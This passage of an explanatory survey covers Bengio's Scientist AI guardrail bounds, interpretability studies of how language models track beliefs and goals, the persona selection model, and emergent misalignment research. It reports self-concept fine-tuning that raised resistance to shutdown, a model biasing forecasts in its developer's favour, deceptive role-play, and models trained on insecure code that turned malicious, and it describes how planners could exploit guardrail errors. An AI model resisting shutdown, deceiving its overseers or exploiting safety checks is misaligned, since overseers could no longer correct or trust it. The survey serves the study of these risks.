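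Suppose at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by no more than 1,000. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither is directly computable in practice.

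To suggest how small R_shell might be, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A network that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation would make most of those 10,000 errors together. If one network in 10,000 in some band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁴, and a C_bad of 100 would raise the bound to 1 per cent.

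A more careful version of the argument uses geometry. A Predictor can go wrong in an enormous number of ways, only some of which matter for a particular harm. Suppose its error points in a random direction in a space of a billion dimensions, 10,000 of which matter. On average, those 10,000 will contain about 0.001 per cent of the squared error, and they are very unlikely to contain a much larger share. This reasoning fails if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors, as the paper acknowledges.

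R_shell also seems hard to estimate for good Predictors, because it would concern randomly initialised networks that happen to predict as well as trained ones, and these are far too rare to collect. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but the estimate could still be wrong even if the search found none.

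A simpler result needs neither factor. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system will then be safe if a guardrail using the exact posterior is safe. The safety of that guardrail is also an assumption, because many answers that each pass it could do harm together. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, raising a one-in-a-million chance to about 2 per cent.

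### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, the safety of agents that use the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors.

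Contextualisation is so far only a list of requirements, with no algorithm that meets them. Somebody also has to define the harm that the guardrail checks for. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because the Predictor doesn't optimise against it.

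None of the three works on LawZero's *Research* page tests the Predictor, so for now the case for the design rests on argument. The only experimental work examines whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, although the 2026 paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model in the same way could provide early evidence. According to a summary of an interview with Bengio that podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars, while a version as large as the leading models would cost billions.

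### Where a hidden goal could survive

An accurate network might still contain a planner with its own goal, often called an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies wherever the errors come from, because an inner optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to cause the specified harm, and the bound covers every such pattern. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out, though the scaffold may include the history of earlier questions in its queries about harm.

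This reply depends on how well training covers the questions that matter. Suppose safety questions make up 1 per cent of the training weight, and 10,000 out of a billion equally weighted safety questions concern one particular plan for a takeover. Getting all 10,000 as wrong as possible would add at most one ten-millionth to an average squared-error loss, so a Predictor could have a very low loss and still be dangerous. The paper requires training to give safety questions a substantial weight, but that doesn't ensure accuracy on every small group of them. Beyond that requirement, the reply relies on the claim that such Predictors are rare.

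One critic of the 2025 proposal worried that several world models might fit the data equally well, and that a very capable system could then pick the one whose answers it preferred. In principle, the posterior removes this choice because it averages over all the models in proportion to their probability. A network that only approximates the posterior might still have some room to choose.

A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Extracting this information is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Scientist AI makes part of this task easier, because a user can ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it. The Explainer's hypotheses are also in ordinary language and affect the final probability, so a false justification should create inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio (2025) argued in the talk *Disentangling Agency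 & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might leave out information it has, but that people could trust its high-confidence answers.

Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge may never be expressed in sentences. For example, part of a network might detect a dangerous chemical reaction from a pattern that no available phrase describes. The Predictor could then underrate the danger even though its explanation contained no false statements. For such cases they rely on the bound, since hidden knowledge would lead to the harms they consider only through a coordinated pattern of errors.

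### Separating claims from facts

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all text consists of claims, so the dataset would contain few plain facts about politics or human motives. The Predictor would have to learn what "it is true that" means in these areas mostly from hypotheses it never sees confirmed. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many claims. For example, if a medicine causes headaches, this could explain complaints from patients in several countries, warnings from doctors and the results of a trial. A model that treated the reports as unrelated would need a separate explanation for each.

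The same pressure could produce the wrong concept, such as "most experts would say x." That concept also explains many texts, and it differs from "x is true" only where the experts are wrong. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress, before research showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A Predictor trained on the earlier literature would need measurements rather than more opinions to tell the two concepts apart. The paper treats its assumptions about meaning as claims to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

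*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, objects that a system trained on human data can play a malicious character, as a pretrained language model can. Contextualisation partly addresses this by training the Predictor to explain the data instead of continuing it. But the 2026 paper also argues that an accurate Predictor would retain the information needed to predict the next word of any text, so someone could ask what Mara would write next and get a simulation of her. Fornasiere and colleagues propose limiting public users to factual questions and blocking questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

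The forum post also argues that correlations can't reveal causes without further assumptions, so a system that never acts can't learn how the world works. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science. That answer seems too strong, because the dataset can include results from experiments people have already run. The Predictor couldn't run a new experiment itself, but it could help people or the scaffold choose one.

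### Turning the predictor into an agent

The Predictor is supposed to have no reason to act, but people can use it to choose actions. One critic pointed out that an AI that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone always makes the move it grades highest. Similarly, Bengio told Wiblin that a program could query an honest predictor for how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then act on the answers.

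If Mara used such a program to become president by 2035, the combined system's objective horizon would extend to at least 2035. The Predictor itself would still not be optimizing for that result. Her goal would be in the scaffold, where an auditor could read it, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights, but the goal could still be harmful.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, use the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. Thresholds set in advance then determine whether the installation goes ahead. The forum post raises a harder case, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail would have to predict what that agent might do.

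An agent that searches for plans can also turn scattered mistakes into a serious danger. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. People asking occasional questions will rarely see one, but a planner that generates a million harmful plans and keeps those that pass will have about 100. The safety bound relies on the idea that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which an honest Predictor is unlikely to make. A planner can provide that coordination by choosing plans that depend on the errors the Predictor does make.

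Lu and Bengio recommend adding further layers of control around the Predictor, including independent checks, monitoring and human approval of important actions. Bengio told Wiblin that he was working on a modified training method for agents that would keep the same kind of guarantee. LawZero listed agents among its current research in July 2026.

Demand for agents is strong, and the forum post predicts that Scientist AI will always lag behind systems that can explore. Bengio thinks that training for truth might make it more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio blamed the lack of investment on the companies' focus on short-term competition, and pointed out that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. A more modest use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would only have to predict whether an action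 will cause harm, but it would have to do so well enough to keep up with the agents it checks.

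## How language models keep other agents' beliefs and goals apart from their own

In the Scientist AI design, every record would state who made a claim and when. Today's language models train mostly on text without such labels, so they have to infer whose belief or wish a sentence expresses. Suppose a model reads that Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and that Ben then moves them to a shelf. Someone may then ask where the keys are, or where Anna thinks they are.

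Psychologists call this a false-belief task. To answer both questions, a model has to keep both locations, connect the drawer with Anna and the shelf with the actual room, and use the wording of each question to choose between them. A model that just replaced "drawer" with "shelf" could answer only the first question. The drawer stays connected with Anna only because she was out of the room when the keys moved.

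Tracking other agents' goals is similar to tracking their beliefs. If Anna wants to own a hotel in twenty years, a model that predicts what she will do today has to represent both that goal and the fact that it is hers. Goal leakage would be a failure to keep track of whose goal it is. Researchers have mostly studied beliefs, which are easier to test because a question about what Anna believes has a right answer.

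### Following one question through a model

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each word, every layer updates a long list of numbers, and components called attention heads bring in information from earlier words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activity of attention heads in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could identify what different agents in a story believed. Steering the same activity substantially changed how well the models answered questions about those beliefs.

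Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model finds the right belief. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the answer takes shape in these stages:

| Layers | Position in the text | What the activity there carries |
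|---|---|---|
| **20–34** | "Carla" and "cup" | The labels "second character" and "second object" |
| **33–38** | "coffee" | Both of those labels, plus "second drink" |
| **34–52** | End of the question | "second drink" |
| **After 56** | End of the question | "coffee" |

The labels record only the order in which things appear. Attention heads copy the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the same two labels reach the end of the question. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step a binding lookback. The model then uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee", a step called the answer lookback.

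They tested this with a second story that reverses the order and uses new drinks, so Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. The question about her cup then leads to the label "first drink". The experimenters copied the activity at the end of the question from this story into the original one. When they copied it from layers after 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 test cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to beer, which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer there, and doesn't appear in the second story. This is strong evidence for the labels, because the copied activity must have represented "first drink" rather than a particular drink.

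The model needs another step to work out Bob's belief about Carla's cup. The experimenters told it to answer "unknown" if a character couldn't know something, so the right answer is "unknown" unless the story adds a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. In layers 10 to 23, that sentence carries a visibility label. Between layers 24 and 31, a visibility lookback uses this label to bring information about Carla to the question. Prakash and colleagues think this information is probably Carla's ordering label, but they couldn't confirm it using stories with only two characters.

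Similar mechanisms appeared in a smaller and a larger model. The experiments included only stories about which the models answered questions correctly, so the results don't explain how models get such questions wrong.

### A shared place for beliefs and facts

Carla's belief about her own cup is true, so asking about it can't show how a model keeps a false belief apart from the facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Their main experiments covered versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets).

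Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the internal activity that controlled which colour a model gave as Anna's belief. When they copied this part from a text in which Anna believed the cup was green, the model answered green. The same part also changed answers about the cup's real colour, with 87 to 95 per cent of its full effect. This part, which they call a value slot, therefore holds a colour without determining whether it is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the cup's real colour.

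The model chooses between belief and reality at the end of the question. There the experimenters copied in a different part of the activity from a text about another object, such as one in which someone believes a door is green. A model that would have answered red now answered blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be. Answers switched from reality to belief in this way in every test. If this part carried a colour, the model would have answered green. Copying in a separate part switched answers from belief to reality. Steele and colleagues call these two parts routers.

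Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy on Anna's belief from 96 per cent to 0. Removing the reality router cut the model's accuracy on the real colour from 100 per cent to 2. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference, so the routers seem to be part of how the model normally works, not just a way for experimenters to interfere with it.

If the text states a belief, the model can record it in the slot directly. If the text describes only what a character saw, the model has to derive the belief, apparently through lookbacks like those that Prakash and colleagues found. Changing which event the character saw changed a derived belief in about 99 per cent of cases, but rarely affected a stated one. When a prompt mentioned neither belief nor reality, as in "The cup is", the models gave the real colour at least 75 per cent of the time.

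These experiments used a small set of sentence templates, mostly about colours. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models handle fiction, hypothetical situations and other times in the same way.

### When the model already knows the answer

In a story about Anna's cup, "reality" is only what the text says is true, because the model has no other information about the cup. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, examined facts that models had learned in pretraining. Mechanist is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other AI models. In one of its examples, a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, then reads that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Mechanist's experiments compared three kinds of question:

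| Name | Question | Does the text mention James's mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| **World knowledge** | Where is the final? | No |
| **Personal belief** | Where is the final? | Yes |
| **Attributed belief** | Where does James believe the final is? | Yes |

"Personal belief" here means the model's own answer. Models from several developers sometimes gave James's answer when asked about the fact, or the fact when asked about James.

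In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on personal beliefs stayed at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on personal beliefs from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on attributed beliefs to 100 per cent. Neither change did much harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

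The two abilities also developed at different times in Pythia-1B. The model was good at reporting beliefs attributed to someone after about 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps, but its ability to keep to the facts after reading someone's mistake improved later and more slowly.

Copying may explain this order. Los Angeles is the only place the text mentions, so a model that copies what it has read will be right about James and wrong about the final. Steele and colleagues found that copying can make a large difference. When they asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thought another believed, it scored 94 per cent if the text contained one colour and 28 per cent if it contained two. The head for attributed beliefs in Pythia-1B may therefore mostly copy, and the heads for personal beliefs may mostly stop the copying.

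Mechanist also used the heads to correct the model's mistakes. A probe identified which kind of question the model was answering, and the system then strengthened the matching heads. One text said that the speaker falsely believed hydrogen's atomic number was 3. When asked what the speaker thought, the model originally gave the true number, 1, but after the change it answered 3. Across all the questions, this method improved Pythia-1B's results by a net 8.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a hint in the prompt.

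Smaller models often fail even on ordinary false-belief stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is present or away. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations as endings to a sentence about the owner. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing and about 82.7 per cent for people.

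Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, in a sample that did not include the leading commercial models. Steele and colleagues used their own test of what a character could see and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Both models are now well behind the best systems.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or wrong, so the verb may help a model separate a belief from a fact. The verb's effect on people was near the middle of the range for the models, but people responded much more strongly than any model to whether the owner had seen the book being moved.

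### Separate storage or separate routes

Wang and colleagues describe separate heads for personal and attributed beliefs, while Steele and colleagues describe a shared slot. These accounts may be compatible, because an attention head moves information and doesn't have to store it. The heads in Pythia-1B could be two routes to the answer. Steele and colleagues suggest that their routers may also be related to the labels that Prakash and colleagues found at the end of the question, but haven't tested this directly.

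None of these experiments measured how easily a model might mistake another agent's state for its own, so what follows is inference. If a model kept Anna's beliefs in a separate store, it would have to copy something out of that store to confuse them with the facts. In a shared store, it already holds "blue" in the same form as "red", so selecting the wrong one is enough to present Anna's belief as a fact. That is roughly what happened when Steele and colleagues removed the reality router.

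A mistake of this kind might be common but brief, because the model makes a new selection for the next question. For the mistake to last, the selection would have to go wrong in the same direction across many contexts, which might happen if training regularly rewarded serving the other agent's goal. A probe of the stored goal alone might not detect the change, because the goal would be unchanged and only its use would differ.

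Models may also differ in whether they mark anything as their own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same message in a conversation as coming from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, internal activity distinguished the model's own messages from the others. No model without this marking could recognise its own earlier messages. But a model can write a message about someone else's goal, so marking who wrote the message doesn't establish whose goal it describes.

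### Evidence about goals

The closest experiment on other agents' goals is about what users want. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end identically, and only an earlier clause shows which one the sender wants. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a probe classified the sender's wish correctly every time, even for phrasings it hadn't been trained on. When the message only implied the wish, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present, the probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time.

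The models didn't always act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies fit that goal, and the rest offered unwanted feedback. Three of the six models had a clear gap between having the information and acting on it. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition raised the figure to 98 per cent, but steering this strong could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism.

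Kwon's results show that a model can represent another agent's goal without acting on it, and that steering the model's internal activity can make the model act on it. They don't show goal leakage, because an assistant is supposed to serve the user's wishes. As with the investor, a test for leakage would apply the same steering in a task with no sender. The user's wish also concerns only the next reply, so the experiment can't show how models handle goals that run for years.

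Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own goals, though only very small ones, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct a list of operations to program, such as checking whether any word in a list was a palindrome. In at least 90 per cent of cases, they could get a description of the next operation from the activity of 122 attention heads, three tokens before the code for it began. When they copied this activity from a Python task into a C++ program, the model wrote the operation in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time, so the activity seems to specify what to do rather than which words to write.

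The model's attention heads repeatedly retrieved information from the user's instructions and compared it with the code written so far. The model didn't appear to carry its goal forward from one token to the next. When the experimenters changed what a wider set of 250 heads retrieved from the instructions, the model switched to a different operation in about 94 per cent of cases.

This makes it harder to say whose goal the model was pursuing, because the goal came from words that someone else had written. A character's goal is also a set of words in the text. Something must normally stop the model from carrying out every goal it reads about, but Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't examine what that is. If it works like the routers for belief and reality, its failure could make the model treat a description of someone's goal as an instruction.

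*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports probes that recovered the location of an agent's goal and the agent's plan for its next several moves. The goal was again the agent's own task. A direct study of leakage would give a model the same goal twice, once as its own task and once as a character's, and compare the network's internal states. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

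### What the model counts as itself

To separate its own goals from those of other agents, a model also needs some boundary around itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) showed that a small amount of training can move this boundary. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. Depending on the version, the model learned that it was its weights, its running process, its family of models, its preferences or its objective. The experimenters filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

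Every version became more likely to reject a proposal that would end whatever it identified with. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for models that identified with their objective to 52 points for those that identified with their running process. Resistance to other changes mostly didn't rise.

Models that identified with their objective had learned to treat any system pursuing the same objective as themselves. They described an identical copy as themselves in 80 per cent of answers, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original models. They approved a plan to shut them down and give their work to the copy 95 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the originals. When they could configure a successor, they chose to make it a continuation of themselves 44 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent.

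For a model with this idea of itself, another agent's goal and its own would be the same goal whenever their content matched. The models' answers also concern what happens after the present conversation, although the training text contained no goals. This suggests that a description of what a model is could lengthen its objective horizon. The evidence is limited because the models chose between options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

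### Why decoding a goal does not show whose it is

A probe can detect information in a network's activity that the network may not use. Steele and colleagues trained a probe at the word for the cup's colour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that could tell perfectly whether the colour was a belief or a fact. But the slot that controlled the answer at that word didn't distinguish between them.

A model can use information about another agent's goal without having that goal itself. Probing and steering should both reveal the investor's wish inside a model that predicts the investor, even if the model's only goal is to earn today's point.

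Watching what a model does may not reveal its beliefs and desires either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the problem using the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can often work out the third. A hungry dog wants food, so its behaviour shows where it believes the food is. Observers can see a language model's actions but are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires.

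Suppose a model advises an investor to wait ten years for a larger payment. It might aim to make the investor rich in ten years and believe that waiting will achieve this. It might aim to get a good rating today and believe that raters like patient advice. Or it might be continuing a text in which a sensible adviser would recommend waiting. Only the first explanation gives the model an objective horizon of ten years. The other two require no objective beyond the present answer.

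Experimenters can rule out some explanations by varying the situation, for example by telling the model that its raters prefer quick profits. But Smith and colleagues point out that changing the prompt may also change what the model believes, or lead it to play a role. They think models that take real actions could give better evidence, because actions can contradict what a model says. They also don't think a belief requires an explicit internal representation, so in their view a probe that finds nothing can't rule out a belief.

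Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the loan summaries in the MONA experiments. The model trained in the ordinary way might have planned to hide its use of nationality from the monitor, or it might have learned a reflex of describing some applicants more critically. They think the reflex is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say they would need to investigate further to tell.

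Role-play makes it especially hard to say whose goal a model is pursuing. In one test, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured the President that everything was safe and described the agent's posture and expression. Smith and colleagues take these details as a sign that it was writing fiction. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to describing itself as Gemini.

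They got a different result when they simply told Gemini in the prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini usually kept to this identity even after they told it to stop role-playing, and they conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If such a prompt also gave Qwen a long-term goal, it would be hard to tell whether Gemini was simulating that goal or had adopted it.

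## How a simulated character's goals become the model's behaviour

Gemini hid a security breach from the President only while it was playing a secret service agent. The character's goal governed what the model wrote, but the effect ended with the role. Other experiments have found effects that last longer, and a character's goal can also reach the outside world without any change in the model. There are at least five routes from a represented goal to behaviour:

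| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Training makes one character more likely** | The model's usual character | A model trained to write unsafe code gives malicious advice |
| **Fine-tuning strengthens a character's features** | Activity inside the network | A model with one stronger feature talks like a villain |
| **A prompt assigns a role** | Only the text the model reads | A model told to maximise a firm's profits lies in negotiations |
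| **Outer software acts on the output** | Nothing in the model | A program sends the emails that a simulated employee writes |
| **An agent copies conduct it sees** | Only the text the model reads | An agent cheats after a teammate's cheat succeeds |

Training may make a villain more likely by strengthening villainous features inside the network, so a single training run can do both. Roles, outer software and teammates do not change the model's weights, so their effects should end when the text or the software changes.

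### The persona selection model

Much of the evidence about training fits the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in February 2026. The account starts from the base model, a language model that has only been through pretraining. To predict text about people, the base model has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas. Like the investor's predictor, it has to represent their goals, which may run for years.

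On this account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model gives a 1 per cent chance to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character puts a security flaw into its code half the time, while a well-meaning one does so 1 per cent of the time, by mistake. After one example of flawed code, the probability of malice is

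(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A second independent example raises the probability of malice to 96 per cent. The malicious character does other things besides writing bad code, so the Assistant becomes more likely to do those too. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability of malice would have stayed at 1 per cent.

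Marks and colleagues think the claim that training only reweights characters like this is somewhat too strong, partly because trained assistants have a few internal features that their base models lack. But the account also explains why a model can learn a behaviour from a description instead of examples. In a 2023 experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although this training had included no German replies.

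### A hidden agent or a neutral simulator

It is unclear whether the Assistant's goals are the only goals in the system. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask because this serves those goals, and could one day take the mask off. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant may want things, but the model only works out what the Assistant would probably do.

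If the model is a neutral simulator, any long-term goal would belong to the character it simulates, so developers only have to make sure that the Assistant's goals are safe. If the model is a shoggoth, it could have its own objective that runs for decades even if the Assistant cares only about the present conversation, and studying the Assistant might not reveal this objective.

On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users talking, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system then pursues engagement even though none of its characters has that goal.

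Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from characters. Training after pretraining may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing simulation of a purposeful person is probably easier than building a new planner. But networks with no pretraining have learned to play superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so enough of it could presumably give a language model goals that belong to no character. Developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour.

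What models write outside conversations is also some evidence against a shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A base model might do the same, and nothing in the output suggests a hidden aim.

A coin-toss experiment is harder to explain if the model is a neutral simulator. Experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decided which of two tasks the user would request. Heads meant a probability problem, among the tasks the model most prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, among those it least prefers. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.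 Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth picture, the model itself has come to share those preferences. On the operating-system picture, training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. The model may instead have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the preference concerned only the next task. The influence also ran in the opposite direction from goal leakage, since the model's usual character affected somebody else's words.

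Such preferences may also bias forecasts. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a test in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This resembles the predictor that overstated the chance of the investor's better option. Here, though, the bias would serve the Assistant's own apparent loyalty to its developer.

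### From insecure code to malicious advice

The best-known evidence that training can change a model's character comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others "emergent misalignment".

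Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the original study found no broad misalignment after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose. The persona selection model predicts this, because only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author. In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers said that the misaligned model mostly refused harmful requests, unlike a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

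In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. In GPT-4o, they found an internal feature that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering this feature could increase or suppress the misaligned behaviour, so a feature for representing other people's bad conduct had apparently come to affect the model's own conduct.

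*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual test overestimates emergent misalignment because it includes several types of answer that shouldn't count as emergent.

### Tracing the villain to its sources

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for where such features come from in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model judged 17 to 35 per cent of the answers to be misaligned, compared with almost none after training on good advice from the same fields.

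They compared the two versions of each model using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to remove an assistant's restrictions. It weakened features for refusing requests, showing empathy and being an assistant.

To find out which features affected behaviour, they steered 126 promising ones in models without the harmful training. Twenty-five of these produced misaligned answers that were still coherent. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature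 for claims about being an assistant instead cut misaligned answers from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The real pretraining data is secret, so they used a similar public collection. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces that weren't directly harmful. The ranking can suggest what kind of text a feature came from, but it can't prove that these documents created the feature.

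Training on the top documents, which had villainous content, didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. When the experimenters tidied the human-written documents into answers to questions, at most 4.6 per cent of the trained model's replies were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4 per cent, with few incoherent replies. New pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0 per cent in the same model. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but it wasn't enough on its own. Vetter and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer structure, or the way models phrase things, explains the rest of the effect.

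They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role rather than create a new one. A model would then represent a villain's goals accurately but attribute them to the wrong character, much as it can confuse Anna's belief with the facts. Model-written fiction may have a stronger effect than the human-written documents in this experiment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, mostly through fiction and role-play.

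### One character or several

If harmful training made a model adopt a single villainous character, the model's behaviour should match its description of itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer in ten attempts at a question.

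| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky financial, medical or sports advice** | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| **Insecure code** | 65% | 0% |
| **Harmful security advice** | 97% | 0% |
| **Harmful legal advice** | 92% | 0% |

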